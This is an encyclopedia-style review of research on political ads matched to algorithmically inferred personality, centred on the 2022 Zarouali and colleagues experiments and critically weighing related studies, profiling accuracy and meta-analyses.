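# Political ads matched to personality inferred by an algorithm: the experiments of Zarouali and colleagues (2022)

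## Personality targeting in politics before these experiments

Political microtargeting is the use of data about individuals to send different political messages to different small groups of voters. Campaigns have always chosen which districts to canvass and where to buy advertising, but their data became more detailed in the 2000s and 2010s. American campaigns combined public voter files with commercial records, and platforms such as Facebook let advertisers pick an audience by its interests. Psychological targeting is microtargeting that groups people by personality, usually inferred from what they do online. For example, a party might send everyone an ad about pensions, in a lively version for outgoing people and a quiet one for reserved people, whereas a party targeting by age might send the ad only to older voters. Brahim Zarouali, Tom Dobber, Guy De Pauw and Claes de Vreese tested psychological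 targeting in two experiments, which appeared online in 2020 and in the journal *Communication Research* in 2022.

Most work on the subject uses the Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology. Its traits are openness (curiosity and a taste for novelty), conscientiousness (order and hard work), extraversion, agreeableness (tolerance and cooperation) and neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and anger). Extraversion, the trait that matters most here, is a scale with shy, quiet and reserved introverts at one end and talkative, energetic and sociable extraverts at the other. Psychologists normally measure it by self-report, asking people to rate how well a series of statements describes them. Campaigns can't give a questionnaire to millions of voters, so inferring personality from online traces attracted a lot of interest.

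The best-known claims about personality targeting came from Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that worked for Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump before the 2016 US presidential election. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said the firm had modelled the personality of every adult in the United States. In his *Written Testimony* to the US Senate (2018), the political scientist Eitan Hersh recounted how Nix said the method worked. The firm would find people who would vote but whose choice was unclear, narrow them to those who probably cared about gun rights, and word a gun-rights message to suit their predicted personality. Much of the personality data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge academic whose quiz app collected Facebook data from about 300,000 users and from their friends. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, later searched the firm's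 servers. Its closing letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020) described mostly standard, freely available software, predictions that were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data, and staff who doubted the company's public statements. Investigators could not determine which of Kogan's data, if any, was used in any particular part of a campaign. Even proof that the data was used would not show that it changed votes. Hersh pointed out that Trump's victory is not evidence that it did, because many other things happened in that campaign. An experiment could have isolated the effect, but he knew of none published by the firm or Facebook.

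The case for psychological targeting assumes that a program can infer personality from online traces and that a message persuades people more when it fits their personality. Either assumption can be false even if the other is true. In answers to senators' follow-up questions, Hersh doubted that Facebook Likes reveal much about personality and that personality reveals much about political attitudes. The second doubt is only partly relevant to matching, because reserved voters could respond better to a quiet ad's style even if their personality did not predict their politics.

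The usual explanation for why a message matched to someone's personality might persuade them starts from the self-schema, the picture people carry of what they are like. People tend to treat a message that agrees with this picture as relevant to them, so they pay more attention to it, take it in faster and remember it better. Krotzek (2019), in *Inside the Voter's Mind*, added two steps for political ads. A fitting message is easier to process, and people tend to like what they process easily. A candidate who talks about what matters to a voter also seems more similar to that voter, which increases trust. Matching doesn't guarantee persuasion, though, because people who pay closer attention can also scrutinize the message more closely, and a weak argument may then be less convincing. Krotzek discounted that risk in his own experiment because he had kept his ads bland.

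### The matching effect

Suppose researchers write two ads for the same party, one in an introverted style and one in an extraverted style, and ask introverts and extraverts to rate each ad's persuasiveness on a 7-point scale. The ratings below are invented.

| Who gives the rating | Introvert ad | Extravert ad |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Extraverts | 3.8 | 4.2 |

Matched ads, whose style fits the person who sees them, average (4.0 + 4.2) / 2 = 4.1, and mismatched ads average (3.6 + 3.8) / 2 = 3.7, so the matching effect is 0.4. Each ad averages 3.9 across the two groups, so neither is better overall and the whole effect comes from who sees which ad. Switching from the introvert ad to the extravert ad lowers the average score by 0.4 among introverts and raises it by 0.4 among extraverts, a pattern statisticians call an interaction.

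In practice, a campaign would choose between matched ads and one well-made generic ad for everyone, since it would have no reason to profile voters and then deliberately send them the wrong version. In the invented example, a campaign that skipped the profiling and showed either ad to an audience split evenly between introverts and extraverts would score 3.9. Perfect targeting would raise that to 4.1, a gain of 0.2, or half the matching effect. A single ad that averaged 4.2 would do better than targeting with these two ads.

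Profiling errors shrink the gain further. If the program classifies 70 percent of people correctly, with errors equally common among introverts and extraverts, the ads it labels as matched average 0.7 × 4.1 + 0.3 × 3.7 = 3.98, and those it labels as mismatched average 3.82. The measured matching effect falls from 0.4 to 0.16, and the advantage over showing everyone the same ad falls to 0.08.

A mismatched ad may also put voters off, in which case a matched ad can do better in the comparison without being especially persuasive. Hersh and a colleague found something like this in experiments with ads aimed at religious, racial and issue groups. Voters who received an ad meant for another group rated the candidate lower, often by enough to cancel the candidate's gains among the intended recipients. The penalty may be smaller for personality, since an ad in the wrong tone is probably less offensive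 than an appeal to the wrong religion. But an experiment with only matched and mismatched ads cannot show how much of the difference comes from the matched ad winning voters over and how much from the mismatched ad putting them off.

### Earlier tests

The largest early evidence came from ads for consumer products. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people, mostly on Facebook. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers relied on Likes, the pages and topics that users had marked as interests. Using a database of millions of users who had taken a personality test and shared their Likes, they calculated the average extraversion score of the people who had chosen each Like. They then aimed ads at users associated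 with the most introverted Likes, such as "Stargate" and "Computers", or the most extraverted, such as "Making People Laugh".

This inference was crude because it relied on one Like per person. The Likes on the extraverted list averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean in extraversion, and those on the introverted list only 0.20 below it. If scores varied about as much within each audience as in the population, a random member of the extraverted audience would be more extraverted than a random member of the introverted one roughly 70 percent of the time. Matz and colleagues reasonably argued that better profiling should produce larger effects than theirs.

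Two of the campaigns compared ads that matched the audience's personality with ads that didn't. One advertised a beauty retailer to British women aged 18 to 40, using five designs for introverts and five for extraverts. The other advertised a crossword app to Americans high or low in openness. A third campaign promoted a puzzle game to American women aged 35 and over who were connected to similar games and who, according to the database, were introverted on average. The researchers compared a text written for introverts ("Phew! Hard day?") with the standard text, in which the company promised intense action. The rates below are calculated from the researchers' counts of people reached and of purchases or installs.

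| Product | People reached | Fitted ad | Comparison ad | Extra purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | 0.015% | 0.010% (mismatched) | 5 |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | 0.66% | 0.51% (mismatched) | 154 |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | 0.37% | 0.32% (standard) | 50 |

Women who saw a matched beauty ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy, but this amounts to one additional purchase for about every 19,000 women reached, and the entire campaign produced 390 purchases. Matching made no difference to clicks on the beauty ads. It raised both clicks and installs for the crossword app, but the gain in installs came from people low in openness, while those high in openness installed the app about equally often whichever ad they saw. Among people low in openness, Facebook showed the matching ad to 18,210 and the other ad to 8,926, so the two groups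 may have differed in more than the ad.

The puzzle game campaign comes closest to the decision an advertiser faces, and there the odds of an install were only 1.15 times as high with the ad matched to personality. But the campaign had a single audience, so it could not show whether the ad's effect depended on personality. The gentler text may simply have been the better ad for any audience, although Matz and colleagues reported additional analyses suggesting that this was not the whole explanation.

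Byron Sharp, a marketing researcher at the University of South Australia, objected in the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute's *Advertising Got Micropersonal* that response rates in the beauty campaign were low throughout, and that introverts clicked more than extraverts on the ad with the highest click rate, which was designed for extraverts. In a press release from UniSA (2018), his team added that for many brands the gains from tailoring beyond time, gender, age and interests would be "very small indeed". The point about clicks is correct and agrees with what Matz and colleagues reported, but it doesn't refute their result on purchases. The retailer paid about £8 in advertising for each sale from a matched ad, against £10 to £16 for a mismatched one, a difference that a retailer would care about. The objection about size is stronger when people apply the result to elections, as they often have.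 In a presidential race most voters already firmly prefer one party's candidate, and Hersh read the research as showing that ads rarely move them. He thought voters were easier to move in primaries and lower-level races, where they know less about the candidates.

Krotzek applied personality matching to political ads, using a fictional candidate whom participants could know nothing about. In November 2017 he recruited 199 American adults through social media, gave them a 20-item personality questionnaire, and showed each one a randomly assigned Facebook-style ad from a set of five. The ads promoted the candidate, an independent running for Congress in Oregon, and each addressed concerns associated with one Big Five trait. For example, the extraversion ad emphasized rewards and social attention, and the neuroticism ad emphasized threats and uncertainty. The ads differed only in their text.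 Krotzek measured how well an ad fit a participant by the participant's score, from 1 to 5, on the trait the ad was written for.

Feelings toward the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 3.66 points for each additional point of fit (p = .044, 95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 7.22). That makes about 15 points between the worst and the best possible fit, although most participants differed much less in fit. Propensity to vote for the candidate, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.07 per point of fit (p = .707), in a model that already takes feelings toward the candidate into account. Krotzek also estimated an indirect gain of 0.22 points through those warmer feelings. That estimate only just differed from zero, and no longer did when he excluded the participants who had finished very fast or very slowly. These results are less clear-cut than the finding people usually cite, that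 matching warms voters to a candidate without winning their votes.

The positive result on feelings is also fragile. Around 40 people saw each ad, and no single ad had a significant effect. To check that each ad conveyed its intended trait, Krotzek had participants rate the candidate's personality, but none of the five differences was significant. Fit did not significantly change the number of thoughts people had about the ad, their emotional response or their trust in the candidate, so the experiment did not support the proposed explanations, although Krotzek did not measure ease of processing directly. The measure of fit is also weak, because an agreeable person who sees the agreeableness ad counts as a good match but may rate any stranger kindly. Krotzek controlled for gender, education and politics, but not for the traits themselves.

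He had no generic ad for comparison. He also measured each participant's personality with a questionnaire, which no campaign could do for a whole electorate, so his experiment tested only whether a message matched to personality persuades.

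## The two experiments with inferred extraversion

Zarouali, Dobber, De Pauw and de Vreese replaced Krotzek's questionnaire with a program that inferred personality from what people wrote. Their experiments therefore covered every step a campaign would have to take: collecting people's text, inferring a trait from it, choosing an ad to suit the trait and placing the ad in a social media feed. Zarouali discussed the work in *Persuasion Effects of Psychometric Targeting and Chatbots* (2020), an episode of the Social Media and Politics Podcast. The podcast's makers described the experiments as attempts to replicate the techniques of firms like Cambridge Analytica.

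The details below come from the abstract of *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting* (2022), a chapter Zarouali wrote for Dutch marketing researchers in MOA's *Tools for Capturing Information to Improve Business Insights* (2021), and later descriptions by journalists and other researchers. None of these sources gives the number of participants, how many returned for the second session, or the size of the effects.

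### Procedure

The researchers built a mock social network called Social Engine, which copied Facebook's colours, fonts and layout and had its main functions, including a news feed, pages and buttons to like, comment and share. In the first session, participants logged in and wrote some posts, messages and comments, as they would on a real network. The researchers, working with the AI company Textgain, then ran each person's text through a personality-profiling algorithm, which labelled the person an introvert or an extravert. Dobber told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that extraverts tend to use certain words and introverts others, and that the algorithm divides people on that basis, according to DutchNews' *Micro-targeting can influence voting choice, UvA research project shows*. The team used only this trait because personality as a whole is so complex.

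Two weeks later the same people logged in again and saw a feed containing a political ad that either matched or did not match their label. They then logged out and filled in a survey, which asked about their intention to vote for the party in the ad. Zarouali and colleagues reported the answers on a scale from 1 to 7. In *Is Personality Key?*, Decker and Krämer (2023) based the measure in their German experiment on this one, using a single question that asked how likely participants were to vote for the party.

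This is a better test of psychological targeting than a questionnaire followed immediately by an ad, because participants had no obvious reason to connect an ad with comments they had written two weeks earlier. Some may still have guessed that the study was about the ad and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but that would have raised the scores of all the ads. Guessing could have produced a matching effect only if participants knew which label the algorithm had given them and which ad was meant to suit it.

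### The ads and the results

Study 1 used GroenLinks, a left-wing Dutch green party. The researchers made one ad for introverts, one for extraverts and a control ad. Decker and Krämer based their own ads on these and on an earlier study. They described the introverted style as weaker language, consisting of questions and suggestions, and the extraverted style as stronger, more confident and dominant. In an invented example, an introverted ad might ask whether it's time to do a little more for the climate and suggest that GroenLinks could be worth considering, while an extraverted ad might announce that GroenLinks will fix the climate and tell people to vote for it.

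People the algorithm labelled introverts reported a higher intention to vote for GroenLinks after seeing the introverted ad, and those it labelled extraverts reported a higher intention after seeing the extraverted one. Zarouali described the advantage of matched ads as statistically significant. He said little about the results for the control ad, which is the closest thing in either study to a generic message. He wrote that extraverts were most persuaded by the extraverted ad, which implies that it also beat the control ad in that group, but he did not give the margin or make the same comparison for introverts. His account therefore supports a matching effect much better than it supports a gain over sending everyone the same ad.

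In Study 2 the researchers used ads for the VVD, a right-wing party that led the Dutch government at the time, and matched them to personality through emotion. Based on earlier research, they expected introverts to be more sensitive to gloomy messages and extraverts to enthusiastic ones. The enthusiastic ad said that the country was more secure than ever and that the VVD would keep people fully protected. The fearful ad said to vote VVD because the country's security was in danger, with more at stake than before. As in Study 1, the matched ads worked better, with introverts more willing to vote for the party after the fearful ad and extraverts after the enthusiastic one. Zarouali mentioned no control ad in this study, so some or all of the difference could be due to mismatched ads putting people off.

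The VVD ads also made opposite claims about public safety, which makes it harder to attribute the matching effect to emotion. A claim that was more convincing to everybody would not change the effect, but one that was more convincing to one group could. For example, if the people labelled introverts were more likely to think that crime was getting worse, they would find the fearful ad more accurate and might see the enthusiastic one as a governing party's empty boast. The ads would then have matched people's beliefs about safety, whatever emotions they aroused. A cleaner test would make the same claim in both ads, such as that the police need more money, and change only the tone.

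Extraversion may also not be the right trait for a fearful ad. Krotzek had aimed his ad about threats at people high in neuroticism. Introverts are on average somewhat more neurotic than extraverts, so some introverts may have responded to the fearful VVD ad because they were anxious rather than because they were introverted.

The researchers can fairly reply that they found the same pattern twice, with parties from opposite sides of Dutch politics and two quite different ways of matching an ad to a person. Two positive results make a fluke less likely than one would, though how much less likely depends on how many people took part and how strong each result was. The objection about safety claims also doesn't apply to Study 1, whose ads differed in style, judging by their descriptions.

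### What the algorithm measured

Zarouali concluded from Study 1 that it is relatively easy to predict people's personality from their text on social media, and that targeting based on the prediction works better. The experiment tested the second claim directly but offers only indirect support for the first, because people with different labels could respond differently to the ads without differing much in extraversion. The researchers controlled which ad each person saw but not who was an introvert, so anything that tends to go with the label, such as age, education or interest in politics, might explain why the two groups preferred different ads.

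The most direct way to check the algorithm's accuracy is to give the same people a personality questionnaire and compare the scores. Zarouali and Dobber (2021), in *Personality and susceptibility to political microtargeting*, set out to do this with text from Twitter, using the self-report as the standard for judging the algorithm. They started this project after the two experiments, which suggests that they considered the algorithm's accuracy an open question. They later compared machine learning with self-report in a preregistered experiment on personality-matched political ads with 280 participants, *Personality and susceptibility to political microtargeting* (2024).

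Writing style, rather than personality, could explain the GroenLinks result. The algorithm inferred extraversion only from people's writing, and the ads also differed in how they were written. Someone who writes with questions and hedges might be labelled an introvert and then like an ad full of questions and hedges because it resembles their own style. If so, a shy person who writes bluntly would prefer the blunt ad. Zarouali remarked in his chapter that writing style reveals a lot about a person. That may be true, but it doesn't show whether the ads appealed to people's style or to the trait behind it.

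This objection applies less to Study 2, because its ads differed mainly in emotion and content. Still, people who wrote gloomy posts might have been labeled introverts and later preferred the gloomy ad. The two-week gap makes a passing bad mood an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out lasting pessimism.

Which explanation is right affects where the method would work, though a campaign might care only that the algorithm picks the more persuasive ad. If the ads matched a writing style, a campaign would need text from each voter and couldn't substitute the Facebook Likes that Matz and colleagues used. Many people read social media without posting much. Those who do post leave far more text than participants could write in one session on Social Engine, which should help an algorithm.

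An inaccurate algorithm makes a matching effect much harder to detect. In *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) found that digital footprints predict only about 5 percent of the variance in personality, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between the predicted and the measured trait. If both follow a bell curve and the researchers split each at the median, the algorithm would put about 57 percent of people in the correct group, compared with 50 percent by guessing. In the invented example in the previous section, perfect sorting gave a matching effect of 0.4 on a 7-point scale. At 57 percent accuracy, the measured effect would be just under 0.06, and a study would need thousands of participants to detect it reliably.

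So unless the two experiments were very large, their positive results need another explanation. The Textgain algorithm may have been much better than the average in the meta-analysis, or the true matching effect may have been far larger than 0.4. The ads may have matched people on something the algorithm detects more easily than extraversion, such as writing style. Chance may also have contributed. The published descriptions don't show which explanation is right, but writing style seems a serious candidate for Study 1, since the algorithm analysed wording and the ads differed in wording.

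Sorting people into two groups raises a smaller problem. Extraversion is a matter of degree and most people are near the middle, so a cut-off gives different labels to people who are nearly alike and the same label to people who are mildly and extremely outgoing. Decker and Krämer avoided this by using each participant's full extraversion score, though a campaign with only two ads needs a cut-off to decide who sees which. The loss of information is moderate. Splitting a bell-shaped trait at its median lowers its correlation with other things by about a fifth, which normally makes a true effect harder to find. It would not by itself create a matching effect where none exists, unless the researchers tried several cut-offs and kept the one that produced an effect, and there is no indication that they did. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports an experiment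 with AI-written messages in which the findings for extraversion were the same with a median split as with full scores.

### From the mock network to an election

Decker and Krämer pointed out that the ads in both studies came from parties that fitted the participants' broader political orientation. The results therefore concern people who were already open to voting for the party, whom the original article calls "persuadables", and don't show whether a well-matched ad could win over an opponent. When Decker and Krämer included ads that contradicted participants' views, matching improved opinions of the ad but not of the party, and had no significant effect on vote intention.

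The restriction makes sense for a campaign, which would rather spend money on people it might win, but it limits the total gain. Suppose a fifth of the electorate is open to a party, and matched ads make these people one percentage point more likely to vote for it than a generic ad would. Even if the ads reached all of them, targeting would add only 0.2 percentage points to the party's share of the vote.

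Persuadable voters may be more common in the Netherlands than in the United States, where researchers have run most experiments on political ads. Chu (2025), in *The persuasiveness of political targeting*, argued that voters in a two-party system usually have a settled allegiance, so ads there mostly mobilize existing supporters. In a multi-party system, people switch parties more readily, often find several parties acceptable, and are easier to persuade. This is a good reason not to dismiss the Dutch results just because American campaign ads have small average effects.

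Both experiments measured stated vote intention on a 7-point scale, straight after participants saw one ad. A higher score may not change anyone's vote. A person who moves from 2 to 3 is still unlikely to choose the party, and one who moves from 6 to 7 would probably have chosen it anyway. We also don't know how long the effect lasted, and an increase that lasted only an afternoon would do little for a party unless it happened on election day.

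The mock network may also have made the ads more effective than they would be elsewhere. Participants knew they were in a study and had been asked to use the site, whereas people on a real platform scroll past most ads among their friends' posts, and an ad's tone can hardly affect people who barely read it. Zarouali called the mock network an ideal controlled environment for the studies, and he was right that the researchers could not have controlled a real Facebook feed in the same way.

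Chu argued, on the other hand, that an experiment with a single exposure could underestimate the influence of campaign ads, which people see repeatedly over weeks or months, if small effects add up. The effects of matched ads might add up too, although Chu noted that repetition can weaken a message as well as strengthen it. If rival parties all match their ads to personality, much of the advantage could cancel out. Without an experiment as long as a campaign, one can't simply scale the Dutch results up or down.

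### The authors' public claims

In his 2021 chapter for marketing professionals, Zarouali wrote that the two studies show that one can *eenvoudigweg* (simply) persuade people to choose a particular party through algorithmic microtargeting. He called the technique an efficient way to influence people politically and told companies that personality data could give them a competitive advantage. The intended audience may explain some of his enthusiasm. He also warned that parties could use emotional ads to exploit people's psychological weaknesses, and argued that any use of the technique must comply strictly with European data protection law.

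"Simply" is too strong, because the participants were already open to the parties and the survey recorded what they intended to do after one ad. Calling the method efficient would require comparing its costs and gains with those of a good generic ad, which Zarouali and colleagues did not do. The abstract's wording, that people "are more strongly persuaded" by political ads that match their personality, is much closer to the evidence, because the experiments compared matched ads with mismatched ones.

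Dobber made a narrower claim to NOS in November 2020, a few months before a Dutch parliamentary election. He said that you can't get a VVD member to vote for GroenLinks, but that microtargeting "could be the final push" a voter needs to choose a particular party. The University of Amsterdam (2020) had summarized his research on microtargeting in general in similar terms that July, saying that microtargeting can be effective and that whether it threatens democracy depends mainly on who uses it. DutchNews added that there was no sign of Dutch parties using personality profiles, although the VVD had aimed ads at tennis fans in the 2018 local elections.

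Dobber's version fits the design far better, because a final push applies to people who already find a party acceptable. It is still a conjecture. A push decides a vote only if the person is almost equally drawn to another party and the effect lasts until they vote, and the published accounts report no test of either condition. Harukawa (2021) made similarly limited use of the result. Other research had found that an ad's effect varies little from person to person, which would leave little to gain from targeting, but Harukawa cited the Dutch experiments as evidence that gains should still be possible.

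## Later tests of personality matching and of the algorithm

In a 2024 experiment, Zarouali, Dobber and Schreuder compared matching by machine learning with matching by self-report. They showed each of the 280 participants a political ad that appealed either to reason or to emotion. Ads that fitted people's personality as measured by a questionnaire were more persuasive, judging by attitudes toward the party and intention to vote for it. The researchers found no significant effect of matching when they used the algorithm's inferences instead. They had preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data, so they had less freedom to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

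The trait was the thinking-feeling dimension of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular test that sorts people into types. Thinkers are supposed to decide by logic, and feelers by their values and the effect on other people, so the researchers counted a rational ad as a match for thinkers and an emotional ad as a match for feelers.

The same ads produced a matching effect when the researchers used the questionnaire, so weak ads can't explain the failure. Most likely, the algorithm put too many people in the wrong group. But finding one significant effect and one non-significant effect doesn't prove that the two differ, and 280 people may be too few to detect the small effect that matching with an inaccurate algorithm would produce.

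The experiment is not a direct replication of the 2022 studies. Thinking-feeling is closest to agreeableness in the Big Five and has little to do with extraversion. The ads differed in whether they appealed to reason or emotion, whereas the GroenLinks ads had differed in how assertively they were worded. The project also used people's writing on Twitter rather than posts written for a mock social network. An algorithm could be reasonably good at inferring one trait from one kind of text and useless at inferring the other trait from the other kind. But the 2024 result does count against Zarouali's earlier, more general claim that personality is relatively easy to predict from what people write on social media.

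The questionnaire result may also overstate the effect of matching. Asking people whether they decide with their head or their heart is close to asking whether they would prefer a rational or an emotional ad. Answering such questions could also make people more likely to respond to an ad in line with their answers if they see it soon afterwards. A campaign that profiles voters from their tweets doesn't ask them these questions, so it has neither advantage.

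Zarouali and Dobber did find support for one part of the usual explanation of matching. People saw matched ads as more relevant, and this perceived relevance statistically accounted for the effect on persuasion. The evidence is only suggestive because people who already like an ad may call it relevant for that reason.

### What profiling errors cost

*Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* (Simchon, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of how accurate such algorithms were before today's large language models. The researchers recruited 1,105 people who commented in fiction-writing communities on Reddit and gave them a Big Five questionnaire. They trained a small version of BERT, an early language model, on comments from 80 percent of them and tested it on the rest, using up to 100 comments per person. The model's estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.33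 on average across the five traits, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Extraversion was the hardest trait to predict. In *Psychological Microtargeting in Online Environments*, a set of slides on the same project, Sutton reported a correlation of 0.26 for extraversion, compared with 0.39 for openness. The test group had only 215 people, so the 95 percent confidence interval for extraversion runs from 0.13 to 0.38.

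If the estimated and measured scores together follow a normal distribution and a campaign splits people at the median, as in the earlier example of 57 percent accuracy, the share of people who land on the correct side is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation. With r = 0 this gives 50 percent, the same as tossing a coin, and with r = 1 it gives 100 percent. With r = 0.26, arcsin(r) is 0.263, and dividing by π gives 0.084, so the algorithm gets about 58 percent of people right.

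Suppose the matching effect depends only on which side of the median a person is really on. The fraction of the effect that remains is then the share of people the algorithm sorts correctly minus the share it sorts wrongly, which is 0.584 − 0.416, or about 17 percent. Random error in an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so detecting an effect about one-sixth as large takes about 36 times as many people.

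| Correlation with the questionnaire | People on the correct side | Effect that survives | Participants needed, compared with perfect sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (low end of the interval) | 54% | 8% | about 145 times as many |
| 0.26 (Sutton's estimate) | 58% | 17% | about 36 times as many |
| 0.38 (high end of the interval) | 62% | 25% | about 16 times as many |
| 0.71 (for comparison) | 75% | 50% | 4 times as many |

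These figures make the null result of 2024 unsurprising. If matching on the true trait had an effect large enough for an experiment with 280 people to detect nine times out of ten, the same experiment would detect it only about one time in twelve using an algorithm that classified 58 percent of people correctly. Restoring the original detection rate would take around 10,000 participants. The null result is therefore good evidence that the algorithm was a poor substitute for the questionnaire, but weak evidence that matching with it had no effect.

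The assumption about the median is probably too pessimistic. Most of the people an algorithm misclassifies are near the middle of the scale, and showing a mildly outgoing person the introverted ad may do little harm. If the matching effect grows in proportion to how introverted or extraverted someone is, the share of it that remains would equal the correlation, or 26 percent. An experiment would then need about 15 times as many people, rather than 36 times as many.

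A campaign could also target only the users whose classification is most certain. If it chose the tenth with the highest estimated extraversion and the tenth with the lowest, it would classify about 68 percent of them correctly. The other four-fifths of its audience would get no tailored ad, so the gain per person targeted would be larger, but the total gain might not be.

These findings don't show how accurate the algorithm in the 2022 experiments was. It came from a different developer and could have been more accurate than the Reddit model, although it analyzed only one session's writing rather than up to 100 comments.

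### An invented party in Germany

Decker and Krämer avoided profiling errors by measuring extraversion with an eight-item questionnaire. Their experiment therefore tests whether the ad styles used for GroenLinks would persuade people even if a campaign knew everyone's personality. They also varied whether an ad matched the viewer's opinions, so they could compare the value of knowing voters' personalities with the value of knowing their opinions.

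The 368 participants were German adults aged 20 to 69. They first rated their agreement with ten statements about environmental policy, and then saw three Facebook-style ads from Demokratie Neu Denken (Rethink Democracy), a party the researchers made up so that nobody would already have an opinion of it. The ads were about coal-fired power stations, bicycle-friendly streets and planting forests. Depending on the participant's group, the ads supported or contradicted the participant's views, in an introverted or extraverted style.

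Matching had a small effect on what people thought of the ads. The more extraverted participants were, the better they rated the extraverted ads relative to the introverted ones, which accounted for 1.75 percent of the variation in ratings (p = .008). Matching accounted for 0.27 percent of the variation in opinions of the party and 0.55 percent in vote intention, and neither result was significant.

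Agreement with an ad's content mattered far more than personality matching. On a 5-point scale, people rated extraverted ads 0.9 points higher when they agreed with the content, and introverted ads 0.7 points higher. Differences among the four groups accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in ad ratings and 7.5 percent of the variation in vote intention, after adjusting for other factors. The percentages for matching were calculated slightly differently, but they were less than a tenth as large, and the difference in method doesn't explain a gap that wide. Knowing voters' views on coal would therefore be more useful to a party than knowing how outgoing they are.

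The result for vote intention is weaker evidence against the 2022 findings than it seems. Decker and Krämer would have needed about 1,300 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.55 percent. Their participants also had little reason to vote for an unknown party after seeing three ads, and the average vote intention was 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The Dutch participants, by contrast, were judging real parties that fitted their general politics.

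Decker and Krämer drew a stronger conclusion, that personalizing the style adds nothing once people approve of an ad's content, but their analysis doesn't show this. They tested whether extraverts and introverts responded differently to ads they agreed with, but left the ad's style out of that test. To find out whether matching works among people who already agree, they would have had to test agreement, style and personality together. That comparison would have been the most informative about the Dutch studies, because their participants were open to the party.

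Decker and Krämer also found that when ads contradicted people's views, those who saw the introverted version were more willing to vote for the party than those who saw the extraverted one, by about half a point on the 5-point scale. They suggested that a forceful message from the other side makes people feel pressured, so they resist it. When people agreed with the ads, the style made no significant difference to their vote intention. These results give a campaign a reason to send everyone the gentler, introverted version instead of profiling voters.

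That finding needs replication, partly because the published results on vote intention contain errors. For example, the confidence interval printed for one difference of 0.6 points runs from −0.49 to 0.31, which doesn't include 0.6. The overall test for differences among the four groups was clearly significant, so the errors don't undermine the main finding about agreement.

### Two meta-analyses

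Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give two very different impressions of how well matching works. Perla and colleagues' analysis of 41 studies gives the less favourable one. They found that digital footprints predict only about 5 percent of the variance in personality and that messages tailored to personality have negligible effects on behaviour. When they controlled for flaws in the studies' design and evaluation, the effectiveness of the whole process, from inferring personality to changing behaviour, approached zero.

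They also found that the accuracy researchers report depends mainly on how rigorous their methods are, and much less on the type of model or data, which may help explain why published figures vary so much. Simchon and colleagues cited a review in which text-based models reached an average correlation of 0.39, well above the 0.22 or so implied by 5 percent of the variance. Sutton reported a test of the Reddit project's model on 123 people from communities about political news, rather than the fiction communities it was trained on. The average correlation across the five traits was 0.24 instead of 0.33. Some of the drop could be chance, but a campaign would always be applying its model to new people.

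Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) found a much more favourable result in *Appealing to motivation to change attitudes, intentions, and behavior*, which pooled 702 experiments with 206,482 participants. The experiments tested messages matched to people's motives, such as their goals, needs and values. Matched messages had an average advantage of r = 0.20 over comparison messages. At that size, someone who saw a matched message would be more persuaded than someone who saw a comparison message about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

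The average varied with how researchers did the matching and what they compared it with.

| Type of experiment | Average effect (r) |
|---|---|
| Matched to a characteristic of the person | 0.17 |
| Matched to the situation or product | 0.22 |
| Compared with a message that conflicts with the person's motives | 0.30 |
| Compared with a generic message | 0.17 |
| Researchers measured the characteristic directly | 0.17 |
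| Researchers inferred it from group membership | 0.14 |
| Researchers created it, for example by prompting people to think about a goal | 0.22 |

The most encouraging result here for supporters of targeting is that matched messages beat generic ones, although by little more than half as much as they beat messages that conflicted with people's motives. This fits the suspicion that matched ads outperform mismatched ones partly because mismatched ads put people off. A campaign's best generic ad might still do better than the generic messages in these experiments, which researchers usually wrote as a baseline rather than as the strongest ad they could make.

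The two averages differ mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues mostly pooled experiments in which researchers either asked people about their motives or created the motive themselves, so an algorithm's errors did not affect the results. Perla and colleagues included the step of inferring personality from digital data. If matching to a known characteristic has an effect of 0.17 and the algorithm's estimates correlate with that characteristic at 0.22, the effect of matching to those estimates is roughly 0.17 × 0.22, or 0.04. An experiment would need more than 5,000 people to detect an effect that small reliably.

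Motives are often closer than personality traits to the decision at hand, which is a better explanation than profiling errors or the kind of outcome measured. For instance, Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues described research in which messages about networking worked better on people who volunteered to build relationships, and messages about helping society worked better on altruists. These messages give people their own reasons for volunteering, whereas an ad in an outgoing tone gives an extravert no particular reason to vote for a party. Profiling errors can't be the whole explanation, because Perla and colleagues found negligible effects on behaviour even for the tailored messages considered separately. Most of the 702 experiments measured attitudes and intentions, but that isn't a sufficient explanation either, since the average effect on observed behaviour was 0.18, though it was only 0.08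 for behaviour that people reported themselves.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues found little overall sign that publication bias had inflated their average. But many interaction effects, the kind of result that personality-matching experiments usually produce, only just reached statistical significance. That pattern can arise when researchers or journals favour positive results. The benefits of matching also declined substantially over time, which is a problem for a party advertising weeks before an election.

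Their selection of studies also left out some of the evidence closest to political microtargeting. They excluded the Facebook campaigns of Matz and colleagues because the enormous audiences would have dominated the average and the ads had gone to groups of very unequal size. They also excluded experiments that analysed a trait as a continuous score, as Krotzek and later Decker and Krämer did.

Even among the experiments they included, results differed widely. They expected 95 percent of true effects to fall between −0.38 and 0.66, so matching can backfire or work unusually well. A strong result for two pairs of Dutch ads would therefore be compatible with a weak average, and a campaign couldn't assume its own ads would do equally well.

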